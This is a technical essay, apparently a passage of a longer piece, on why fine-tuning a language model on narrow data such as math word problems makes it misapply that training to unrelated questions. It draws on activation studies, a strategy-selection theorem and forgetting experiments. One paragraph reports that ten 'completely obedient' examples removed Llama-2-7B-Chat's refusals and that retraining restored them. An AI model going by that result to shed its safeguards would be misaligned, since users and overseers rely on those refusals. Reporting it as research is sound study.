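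More direct evidence comes from activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They ran each model, and the model it was fine-tuned from, on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. If fine-tuning had affected only prompts from the training task, this average should have revealed little about that task.

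When the researchers amplified the difference and added it back while the model was writing, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. A model trained on risky financial advice responded to an unrelated chat prompt with a pitch for high-growth stocks. Amplification makes the effect much stronger than in normal use, but the underlying shift was present on text unrelated to finance.

Minder and colleagues tested whether this constant shift helped with the training task. In three small models trained on false facts, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the shift with the parent model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data went up in all three. On ordinary text it went down in two, and the result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because almost any such replacement disrupted that model. In at least two models, then, the shift helped with the fine-tuning data and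 did harm elsewhere, much as u does in the toy model. The researchers propose a similar explanation, that the model can lower its loss by constantly representing what all the training examples have in common.

Some changes in a fine-tuned model's answers don't come from the task it was trained on. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned models on data designed to encourage no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training still shifted the measured traits about half as much as training on a different trait typically did. The paper measured character traits rather than answer formats, so the proportion may not carry over to math. Still, to test whether the math format caused a change, a developer should compare the math model with both its parent and a model fine-tuned on neutral data.

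### Which features carry the spillover

The most widely shared feature of prompts is often the chat template, the fixed text and markers that software places around each user's message. If a developer uses the same template for training and for later conversations, the model begins every response right after the same marker. During math-only training, a calculation always follows that marker. The template can therefore become a cue for calculating, even though it is the same for a word problem and a question about Hamlet.

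Sun and Dredze found that what a model learns can depend on the form of the prompt. Fine-tuned models scored lower when tested with only the bare input and output than with the training format or written instructions. Matching the training format was especially important for early checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions well. A habit tied to a distinctive prompt format may rarely appear without that format, so using the format for every prompt gives the habit many more chances to appear.

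The wording of the question also matters, as the refusals about Python processes show. A word problem usually contains several numbers and ends with a question, often starting with "how many". Unrelated queries have only some of these features.

| Feature of a typical word problem | "Who wrote Hamlet?" | "Who was US president in 1865?" | "How many moons does Mars have?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chat template | Yes | Yes | Yes |
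| Ends with a question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asks "how many" | No | No | Yes |
| Contains a number | No | Yes | No |

If each feature makes a calculation somewhat more likely, the Hamlet question should be the least likely of the three to get one. We can't tell from the table which of the other two is more likely to get one, because that depends on how strongly the network responds to each feature.

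Visible features are also only a rough guide to which prompts the network treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity from the activations that prompts produced before the narrow fine-tuning. Prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts later shifted in more similar ways. The overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely the shifts matched in a middle layer, compared with about 3% for a random control, but only about 26% in the last layer. The study did not isolate the effects of templates, question forms or numbers.

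A developer could isolate the cues that make a model treat a question as math by changing one feature of the question at a time. For example, "Who wrote the play Hamlet?" and "Who wrote the 5-act play Hamlet?" have the same answer, but only the second contains a number. If the math-tuned model calculates more often when asked the second question, and the original model does not, the number is probably a cue.

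## Is the old ability destroyed, or does the model pick the wrong kind of answer?

A math-tuned model might answer "Who wrote Hamlet?" with a count of scenes for either of two reasons. Training may have overwritten whatever in the parameters linked Hamlet to Shakespeare (lost skill), or the link may still be there but the model treats the question as one that calls for a calculation (wrong task selection). In the formula from Tang and colleagues, lost skill lowers p(answer | prompt, literature), while wrong task selection lowers p(literature | prompt).

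An ordinary accuracy test can't separate the two, but other tests can.

| Test | If the model has lost the skill | If the model selects the wrong task |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the first words of a proper answer, such as "The author of Hamlet is" | It gives a wrong name | It continues with "William Shakespeare" |
| Briefly retrain it on other factual questions, none of them about Hamlet | The answer about Hamlet stays wrong | The right answer returns |
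| Undo only the change that fine-tuning made to all prompts alike | Little improves | Most of the old answers return |
| Compare the probabilities of several authors' names | Shakespeare no longer leads | Shakespeare still leads, even if every name has become improbable |

A model can have both problems, perhaps for different facts or at different points in training, so it also matters how much of the damage each causes.

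### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Wrong selection can be enough to cause the failure by itself. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, prove this for a simplified model that answers a prompt x in two stages. It picks a strategy z from a fixed list and then produces an answer y with that strategy:

π(z, y | x) = π_θ(z | x) · π_w(y | x, z)

The parameters θ control the choice of strategy, and w controls the answer. Each prompt x has fixed features φ(x), and each strategy z has its own weights θ_z. The probability of strategy z is proportional to exp(θ_z · φ(x)), so a strategy is more likely when its weights match the prompt's features.

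In SFT, each training prompt x_i comes with one demonstrated strategy z_i and one answer, and training raises the log-probability of both. The effect on a new prompt x′ depends on its overlap with the training prompts:

c(x′, x_i) = φ(x′) · φ(x_i) / ‖φ(x_i)‖²

The overlap is 1 if the two prompts have identical features and 0 if they have nothing in common. It can also be negative. Each strategy then gets a score for the new prompt, which is the sum of the overlaps with the training prompts that demonstrated it:

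score(z, x′) = Σ c(x′, x_i), summed over every i with z_i = z

According to the paper's Theorem 4.3, once training has converged, the model uses a strategy on x′ with nonzero probability exactly when no other strategy has a higher score. If S(x′) is the set of strategies with the highest score, then

π_SFT(z | x′) > 0 ⟺ z ∈ S(x′)

The theorem also covers correctness. A strategy is valid for x′ if it can lead to a right answer. The probability of choosing a valid strategy tends to one if every strategy in S(x′) is valid, and to zero if none is, however strongly the parent model preferred a valid strategy.

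### When every demonstration is a calculation

In math-only training, we can treat every demonstration as an example of the same strategy, "calculate". The score of "calculate" for a new prompt is the total overlap C = Σ c(x′, x_i). All other strategies score zero because no demonstration used them, so whether "calculate" scores higher depends only on the sign of C.

| Total overlap C with the word problems | What the model does after unlimited training |
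|---|---|
| Positive | It always calculates |
| Zero | Every strategy remains possible |
| Negative | It never calculates, and every other strategy remains possible |

The Hamlet question shares at least a chat template and a question form with the word problems, so its total overlap with them is probably positive. If so, the simplified model would eventually answer it with a calculation every time, even if it did so only once in a million attempts before fine-tuning.

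A model can pick the wrong kind of answer without losing the old ability. For their results on reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues also assume that the features used to produce answers to the new prompt don't overlap with those used for the training answers. Under that assumption, SFT would leave the answer stage for the Hamlet question unchanged. The model might still have a 99% chance of producing "Shakespeare" when it recalled a fact, but it would no longer answer by recalling facts.

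The proof also shows that the process can be slow. In the math-only case, the odds of calculating on the new prompt eventually grow in proportion to t^C, where t is the amount of training. Making the odds ten times higher then takes ten times as much training if C is 1, 100 times as much if C is 0.5, and ten billion times as much if C is 0.1. A prompt with a small positive overlap may therefore never fail in practice, even though the theorem's limit is the same.

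The toy model with three adjustable numbers is a case of this theorem with C = 0.5, so its log-odds for factual questions rose half as fast as those for math prompts. With unlimited training, it too would treat every factual question as math.

### How far real fine-tuning departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes that the features φ stay fixed during training. In real networks they change, but this may not matter much. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* found that the pattern of similarity between prompts barely changed during fine-tuning. A bigger difference is that a real model doesn't choose from a list of strategies. It writes one token at a time, and it can begin a calculation and still answer "Shakespeare".

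The proof also requires the training prompts to be orthogonal, meaning that no two of them overlap. GSM8K doesn't meet this condition, since hundreds of its problems involve people buying things. Cheng and colleagues note that the analysis extends to a weaker condition, linearly independent features, where no prompt's features are a weighted sum of the others'. For GSM8K, this still requires at least 7,473 separate features.

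The theorem's least realistic assumption is that training runs to convergence. The probability of the demonstrated strategy approaches one but never reaches it, and developers usually stop after a few passes through the data. Cheng and colleagues stopped their SFT runs after one and a half. The theorem therefore predicts the direction in which math-only training pushes a model better than it predicts how far the model moves.

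The paper's comparison of strategies before and after training also covers only a model trained with reinforcement learning. The strategies were different ways to solve the same problem, such as a binary search or a check of every pair. Treating "calculate" and "recall a fact" as two strategies is a reasonable extension, but the experiments don't test it.

### The mixture over domains

Tang and colleagues' formula, which comes from a Bayesian account of language models, has the same two parts, but with domains instead of strategies. They use this mixture over domains to describe the parent model. They assume that the fine-tuned model is an expert in its own domain and nearly always identifies queries from that domain correctly. These assumptions don't specify which domain a math-tuned model would infer from a question about Hamlet. Theorem 4.3 addresses such cases by describing how demonstrations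 of one strategy change the choice of strategy on other prompts.

Bayes' rule gives a feel for which prompts should fail first. The odds of the math domain against the factual one are

p(math | prompt) / p(factual | prompt) = [p(prompt | math) / p(prompt | factual)] · [p(math) / p(factual)]

Suppose that math-only training makes the last ratio 1,000 times larger and leaves the others unchanged. If the parent's odds of treating the Hamlet question as math were 1 to 10,000, they become 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If its odds for the question about the moons of Mars were 1 to 50, they become 20 to 1, or about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same change can ruin one answer and have much less effect on another. In Cheng and colleagues' account, the multiplier also grows with the overlap between prompts, so the Mars question would probably have both higher starting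 odds and a larger multiplier.

If the model has only selected the wrong domain, a prompt with stronger cues ought to help. One control experiment in the nutrition study seems to count against this, but its prompt also pushed the fine-tuned models further toward the wrong domain. Tang and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model its own first reply and asked for a final answer. The models recognized input unrelated to food only 17.9% of the time, compared with 22.6% without this step. The parent models, given their own replies in the same way, reached 99.7%. The instructions told the models to treat the first reply as helpful unless it had concrete errors, and for the fine-tuned models that reply was usually an invented nutrition estimate.

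It's harder to tell whether the mT5 model trained on True/False answers lost its old ability. It kept replying "True" to requests for summaries even though the prompt included a worked example of summarizing. A strong enough shift in which kind of answer the model picks can outweigh such an example, so prompting can show that an ability survived but not that it was lost.

### One direction in the activations

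Measurements inside fine-tuned models give more direct evidence of a change that affects all prompts alike. The constant shift that Minder and colleagues found on ordinary text is an average of activation differences:

δ_j = h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(parent)

Here h_j is the list of activations at token j in the middle layer. Changes specific to one text mostly cancel in the average, which leaves roughly the change fine-tuning made on every text.

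This shift carries enough information to identify the training data. The researchers gave an AI agent some answers written with the shift amplified and a list of the words most closely linked to the shift, and let it send five queries to the models. The agent identified the broad subject of training, or something close to it, for 91% of the 33 models. A similar agent that could send 50 queries but saw no activation results did so for 39%.

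In symbols, the ablation experiment, which put the parent's values back along the shift, computes

h_new = P · h_parent + (I − P) · h_fine-tuned, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies along the average difference δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The intervention described earlier made all three tested models worse on their training data and two of them better on ordinary text. The control used 64 other directions, each the difference between the parent's activations at two random tokens of chat data. On average, intervening along these directions had almost no effect on the loss, except in Gemma 3 1B.

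Changing one direction in the middle layer made the two models better at predicting ordinary text, which should not have happened if fine-tuning had simply erased what they knew about it. At least some of the damage was therefore reversible. But a lower loss on web text doesn't show that the models can answer questions correctly, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the damage this direction explains.

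None of the 33 models was fine-tuned on math. Twenty were trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six on a word-guessing game and one on sequences of numbers. Math training may leave a weaker trace. Models adapted to somewhat broader fields showed weaker traces, general chat tuning left little or none, and mixing unrelated text into the training data shrank the shift. GSM8K has a very uniform format but covers many everyday subjects, so it is hard to predict how strong a trace training on it would leave.

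### Recovering facts the model seemed to have forgotten

The clearest way to test whether a damaged model still has its old knowledge is to retrain it on some of the old material and then ask it about the rest. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* describes such a test with invented biographies. The researchers trained a model from scratch on the details of 100,000 fictional people, such as birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on questions about the original people fell to about 10%.

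They then took saved copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each with a single pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions included none of the tested facts, and a model can't guess a fictional person's birthday. Copies from the first 150 steps still answered nearly 100% correctly, and copies from the end of training answered 96% correctly, compared with about 20% without retraining. The retrained copies were also graded more strictly, because their answers had to match exactly, while the accuracy without retraining counted only the first token.

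So the model had kept almost all of the facts, even though it could no longer produce most of them. This shows that knowledge can survive a sudden collapse in accuracy. But the old and new questions both asked for personal details in the same format, so the model wasn't choosing between two kinds of task, as a math model does when it treats a question about Hamlet as a math problem.

The same paper reports a much quicker recovery in a safety experiment. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all the harmful requests in a standard test set. After fine-tuning on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient, it refused none. The researchers then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals, and its refusal rate rose to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, since even a model with no safety training might learn to refuse from ten examples.

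In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks, one after another, including math and code completion. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then recovered while the model was learning a later one. The model could hardly have relearned the earlier task from data for a different one, so it must have kept much of the skill.

### When the right answer still ranks first

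*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a failure that looks more like choosing the wrong kind of answer than losing the old ability. The researchers trained a small Transformer on two groups of fictional people, A and B, whose details came from separate sets of possible answers. For instance, group A's cities came from one half of a list and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from group B's sets.

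Recall of the facts about group A fell to 12%, mostly because the model switched to answers from the wrong half of the list. For 86% of those facts, it still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in group A's half. The model regained many of the old facts as training on the new people continued, although the training data never mentioned group A again.

A simplified version of the network explains the collapse. The internal representation of each fact has a part that all facts share and a part of its own. During fine-tuning, the representation h_a of an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

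dh_a/dt ≈ −α · (average error signal from the new facts)

where α measures how much the facts share. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all of them move together and stay distinguishable from one another. The new answers all lie in the same half of the list, which makes the individual error signals agree instead of canceling out. The shift plays much the same role as u in the toy model.

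The recovery comes from normalization, which rescales the network's activations to a fixed size. As the shared part grows, the parts that distinguish one fact from another shrink. This eventually hurts recall of the new facts too, so further training reduces the shift.

The researchers checked this explanation in the Transformer by subtracting the average change from the scores the model gave to possible answers. The collapse disappeared, and only a slow decline remained.

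### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, a small open model trained on real text. They tracked 422 facts, of which it recalled 87%, and fine-tuned it in separate runs on details of fictional people and on the manufacturers of real products. They then removed the strongest single direction of each weight matrix's change since the start. This direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

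| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the removal | Share of the drop undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 83% |
| Fictional people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 65% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | All of it |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 75% |

The last column compares the improvement with the total drop from 87%. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

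After 400 steps, the removal also cut recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% for the fictional people and from 100% to 66% for the products. But it helped recall of the old facts more than undoing some of the training would have. When both versions recalled 34% of the facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

In the first 25 to 30 steps of training, the same model's recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, although the training data contained none of them. The model had originally missed 54 facts. For 47 of these, it already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers, but it ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Every fact that improved was one of the 47. Fine-tuning on documents full of facts had made the model more likely to state an answer, without changing which answer it ranked highest.

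The run with real products is probably the better comparison for math. In that run, recall of the old facts never recovered by itself. A product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift kept helping with the new facts and training never reversed it. Similarly, the habit of calculating helps with every word problem. If the comparison holds, more math training would not fix the failure.

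### Evidence of real loss

In both runs, the removal undid less of the damage after 400 steps than after 80. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* attributes this to a second, slower process in which each old fact drifts in its own direction, so no single correction can reverse all the drifts. In the small Transformer, the share of old facts whose correct answer ranked first within its half fell from 86% to 83% after 500 steps.

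Over a long training run, this slow drift can cause most of the lasting damage. In the simplified network, the researchers prevented the collapse by blocking the shared shift at every training step. But after 5,000 steps, that network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% for one trained without the block. The drop from nearly 100% to 96% in the biography experiment may be a milder case of the same damage.

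These losses all occurred while models were learning new facts about people or products. Word problems contain few facts worth memorizing, so math training might overwrite less. But math training also changes how the model writes whole paragraphs, and these experiments only tested short answers.

### What the evidence favors

When the failure appears early and suddenly, the better explanation is that the model picks the wrong kind of answer. It seems unlikely that 150 training steps could erase facts about 100,000 people, and retraining showed that they had not. Longer training makes some real loss more likely. In OLMo 2 1B, up to about a third of the drop remained after one direction was removed at step 400. That is only a rough measure of what the model had lost, because removing one direction may not undo the whole shared shift.

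The evidence for math models is still indirect, but a direct test would take little compute. A developer could fine-tune a model on GSM8K until it answers factual questions with calculations, then retrain it briefly on ordinary questions about rivers and chemical elements. If the model then correctly names the author of Hamlet, the math training did not erase that fact.

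## When does a model trained only on math still answer other questions normally?

It may be hard to make a model answer factual questions with calculations just by fine-tuning it on GSM8K. Hewitt and colleagues found that models fine-tuned only on math answered most other requests in ordinary prose. They had thought that models trained on a single task might "exhibit the task behavior for any input, like generating math", or else break and write poor text.

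### Five narrow tasks

The experiment started from two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. If a model saw many instructions with good answers during pretraining, its ability to follow instructions later is less surprising. OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any such data, but nobody outside Meta could be sure whether Llama-2's developers had.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of five tasks. The math copy trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The others trained on 374 requests for short Python programs, 571 poems requested by title, 1,000 recipes requested by dish name, or 1,000 chess games. In the chess data, the prompt gives the two players' ratings and the response lists the moves.

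For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each base model on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied instructions with good responses. A language model then judged whether the narrowly trained model or the LIMA-trained model better answered each request in AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions. The scores are corrected for answer length, and 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
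|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Math training gave the highest win rate for both models. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on GSM8K wrote that some names are self-explanatory and others come from Native American tribes. It got some details wrong, such as tracing Georgia to "the King of Georgia", but it didn't calculate anything. The model trained on poems also answered in prose, and the one trained on recipes wrote a hyphenated list like a list of ingredients, but the one trained on chess replied with a chess game.

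### How the format fades

Hewitt and colleagues also checked how the GSM8K model's answers changed with the prompt. For each LIMA instruction, they measured how similar it was to GSM8K's problems, and whether the model's response was closer to GSM8K's solutions or to LIMA's responses. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared.

When an instruction closely resembled a word problem, the model answered in GSM8K's style, with its mathematical notation. It answered most other instructions normally, and the only obvious over-application of that style was a final `####1` or something similar.

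The marker may carry over to more kinds of questions than the calculations do because it is the same in every training response, while the calculations depend on the problem. The network may also represent the end of an ordinary answer much like the end of a math solution, even when the two prompts have little in common. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

### Why a little training is enough

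The researchers' explanation is that a base model can already tell which responses suit an instruction, but it gives all of them a low probability. To test this, they took pairs of instructions with their responses and checked how often

p(its own response | instruction) > p(the other response | instruction)

This held 80.4% of the time for the Llama-2 base model and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, it held 74.5% of the time before tuning and 74.3% after. Guessing would give 50%. The base models could therefore match responses to instructions about as well as the tuned ones, even though they rarely produced a good response themselves.

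If that is right, a model shouldn't need to see instructions during fine-tuning. The researchers trained both models on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank, a method they call response tuning. The response-tuned Llama-2 won 43.3% of comparisons against the version trained with instructions, and OLMo won 43.7%. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the question, which could have partly revealed the missing instructions. But after the researchers rewrote the 99 responses that seemed to do this, OLMo still won 43.3%. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template with "A" and "B" lowered Llama-2's win rate only to 41.8%.

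The researchers even got Llama-2 to follow some instructions without training it. They wrote a small program that adjusts the probability of each possible next token w after the text x:

p_new(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The program gives each token a score r, and p_rules is proportional to e^r. It has three rules:

- The score of the token that ends the response rises by 0.06 with each token written. After 100 tokens, the score is 6, which multiplies that token's weight by about 400.
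- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. For example, a left angle bracket gets −4, which cuts its weight to about 2% of what it was, and an exclamation mark gets +1.
- Every token already used in the response gets −1.5, to discourage repetition.

With these rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one of them lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

The rules contain no facts and don't match answers to questions, so the base model must have supplied both the knowledge and the ability to give relevant answers. GSM8K training could help in a similar way. Each example is a question followed by a short, relevant answer, which may be enough to make the model answer other questions instead of continuing them. Math training would then make the model more likely both to calculate and to simply answer, and the second change can matter more for a base model.

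### What a 24% win rate shows

The win rates show that math training moved the models toward ordinary answers, but a model with a win rate of about 24% can still give many bad answers. The three-rule program did slightly better than GSM8K training on Llama-2, yet it answered a question about how the states got their names by describing the size of the United States and its first European settlers.

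The win rates also don't show how often the models calculated when they shouldn't have. A judge can prefer the other answer because of an invented sum, a false fact or dull writing, and all three count equally as losses. The study doesn't report what share of the answers contained calculations.

Two choices in the experiment may have made the failure look rarer than it was. First, the models always wrote the most probable token. As in the toy model, this hides any tendency to calculate that stays below 50%, so random sampling might have produced more unwanted calculations. Second, the researchers tried between 5 and 20 passes through the data and kept the number that worked best on 56 general instructions. This favors the version that is least likely to treat other questions as math, while a developer who wanted a math model would probably choose the version that solved the most math problems.

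The biggest limitation is that the base models had little question-answering ability to lose. We can't use a rise from 2.4% to 23.7% to predict what the same training would do to a model that already answered questions well.

### Tests on newer base models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly address that objection in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, where they trained newer base models on math alone. Before that training, one of the models, Qwen3-14B-Base, met 64.2% of the individual conditions in IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, so training on math could have lowered its score noticeably.

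The researchers trained on about 20,000 math problems, going through the full set eight times. In one version of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. Another version paired the same problems with human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps. The AlpacaEval figures below are scores from a model trained to rate answers, not win rates.

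| Base model | Test | Before training | Checked Qwen3-32B solutions | NuminaMath solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | IFEval | 64.2% | 71.7% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | AlpacaEval | 0.53 | 2.11 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 54.8% | 63.7% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | −0.13 | 1.85 | −0.70 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | IFEval | 51.1% | 52.6% | 39.1% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | AlpacaEval | −0.84 | 1.23 | −1.55 |

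All three models got better at general requests after training on the first set of solutions and worse after training on the second. Math-only training can therefore improve a model's other answers even when the model could already follow many instructions, but training on the same problems with different solutions can make those answers worse. GSM8K's solutions are short and human-written too, so GSM8K might not have helped these models.

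*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found that response tuning also works on newer models. The study tested four base models, including Gemma-2-9B, and human evaluators found about 90% of Gemma-2-9B's answers acceptable. Models with ordinary instruction tuning were still better at details such as where to put requested keywords.

The same researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on excerpts from news articles, again without prompts. When asked how bees make honey, the model gave a short, sensible explanation instead of a news report. In training, a news excerpt had always followed the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the marker alone evidently didn't become a cue for writing news. But in the test a user's question came before the marker, whereas in training nothing did. GPT-4o had also rewritten the excerpts in a friendly,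 conversational style, so the model wasn't trained on raw news.

Math training can also do moderate harm without causing a collapse. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), fine-tuning on iGSM, a set of synthetic grade-school problems, raised three models' math scores from 14–23% to 93–97%. Their general scores fell by about 8 percentage points. These averages don't show whether the models did calculations on questions that didn't call for them.

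### Why other models fail

The nutrition models gave carbohydrate values for requests unrelated to food, while the models trained on GSM8K mostly gave ordinary answers. The two groups of models differed in several aspects of their training.

| | GSM8K models | Math models with checked solutions | Nutrition models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Hewitt and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
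| Parent model | Base | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| Training examples | 1,000 | About 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Training steps | About 80 to 320 | 640 | 1,570 |
| Examples per step | 64 | 256 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (Llama-2), 0.000003 (OLMo) | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Unrelated requests | Given on their own | Given on their own | Inserted into the nutrition prompt |

#### Learning rate

The learning rate affects how much general ability a model loses during fine-tuning. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four small base models on chat data. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates scored lower on general tasks.

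Pursuing a small extra gain on the new task can also cause large losses elsewhere. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions. With settings chosen to balance new and old abilities, the model gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on a set of other tests. Choosing the settings by chemistry score alone added 2.2 points on chemistry but lowered the other scores by a further 7.1. Most of the decline was on tests that required a written response, while multiple-choice scores fell less. We would expect this pattern if the model still had much of its knowledge but chose the wrong kind of answer.

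Still, the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same for the Llama-2 math model and the nutrition models, and five times higher for the Qwen3 models that improved. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that models with more pretraining change more when fine-tuned at a fixed rate, so the same rate may have a stronger effect on newer models. But that doesn't explain why the Qwen3 models improved, since their base models are also new.

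#### Number of steps

The GSM8K models were trained for far fewer steps than the nutrition models, but a short run doesn't always keep a model answering other questions normally. The mT5 model trained on True/False answers was already responding to most trivia questions with True or False after 300 steps, which is within the range used for GSM8K. Joshi and colleagues found that severe losses began early in training, so fewer passes through the data would not have prevented them.

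More training can help. Ren and colleagues also trained models on solutions that included long passages of trial and error. Qwen3-14B-Base's scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval were below their starting values after one pass through this data, but above them after eight. Its responses were longest around the time its scores were lowest, so it seems to have copied the length of the training solutions before it learned to use the extra reasoning well. Scores eventually fell when the researchers both doubled the number of passes and used a high, constant learning rate.

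This recovery doesn't fit the toy model or the theorem from Cheng and colleagues. Both predict that over-application keeps growing as long as the new prompt overlaps with the training prompts. They leave out the possibility that further training improves the model's answers in general or changes which prompts it treats as similar.

#### Starting model

The starting model could explain much of the contrast, but the evidence is indirect. Math training can teach a base model to answer questions, whereas an instruction-tuned model already has that habit and can only keep or lose it. The eight math models that Tang and colleagues tested were trained from instruction-tuned models and scored an average of 18.6 points lower than those models on IFEval. Qwen3-14B-Base gained 4.7 points from training on similar long solutions, although InternLM2.5-20B lost 4.2. The two studies used different training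 data and scored IFEval differently, so the comparison is rough.

*How2Everything* (2026) provides a closer comparison, between base and instruction-tuned versions of three models trained on the same how-to instructions. The base versions' scores changed by between −0.3 and +1.2 points, while the instruction-tuned versions lost between 1.2 and 8.2 points. But the test used how-to questions like those in the training data, so it doesn't measure whether the models over-apply their training to unrelated queries. Starting from a base model also doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid this problem, since mT5 had no instruction tuning either.

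#### Distance between prompts

The similarity test on the GSM8K model is direct evidence that the distance between prompts matters. That distance may also partly explain why the nutrition models did so badly, since Tang and colleagues put each unrelated request inside the nutrition prompt to imitate an app whose users enter something other than a meal.

However, a model can fail to answer other questions normally even when they look different from its training prompts. The chess model's prompts consisted of two player ratings, which look even less like a question about the names of US states than a math word problem does, yet it answered almost everything with chess.

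#### Variety of answers

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chess model failed partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves, such as "1. e4". The model could therefore learn to start every response in almost the same way, and after an opening move the natural continuation is another move. The True/False data was even more uniform. GSM8K solutions begin with many different words, often a name from the problem such as "Natalia", so the model has no single opening to copy.

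This could plausibly explain why math-only training did so much less harm than chess, but the five datasets also differ in subject, length and language, and nobody in these studies varied only the opening words. If the explanation is right, some math datasets are riskier than GSM8K. For example, if every solution began with "Let's calculate", the model might learn to start an answer about Hamlet that way too.

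## Does it matter whose solutions the model learns from?

The solutions can matter as much as the problems. Ren and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems could improve or worsen its answers to general requests, depending on which solutions it learned from. Several studies have also found that training a model on solutions it wrote itself does less damage to its answers to other questions.

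### One base model, two kinds of math training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on about 47,000 math problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trained on step-by-step solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained wrote 16 attempts at each problem. The RL method, GRPO, compares the attempts at each problem and makes correct ones more probable and incorrect ones less probable.

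| Test | Contents | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Math problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | Requests with checkable conditions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

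The two methods improved math and science by similar amounts, but SFT lowered the other four scores and RL raised them. The SFT column shows a model trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote in its thinking mode, where it works through a problem at length before answering. Another SFT model learned from solutions Qwen3-32B wrote with thinking turned off. It improved less on MATH500, to 77.2, and its IFEval score fell just as far, to 41.4.

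Training on problems from more subjects did not prevent the damage. Huan and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B answer questions from a collection of 232,000 that covered chemistry and business as well as math. After SFT on those answers, the same base model scored 31.7 on IFEval. A model that another team had trained with RL on the same collection scored 72.0.

The researchers also compared more than 20 published models, using an index that divides a model's average relative gain on non-reasoning tests by its average relative gain in math. In their main comparison, the index was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for four of the five RL models. However, seven of the SFT models were trained from instruction-tuned models, while all the RL models were trained from base models, which had less instruction-following skill to lose. The index also exaggerates small changes in low scores. The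 highest value among the RL models came mostly from a rise on CoQA from 0.3 to 1.3, which counts as a gain of over 300%.

### How much of the drop is answer format?

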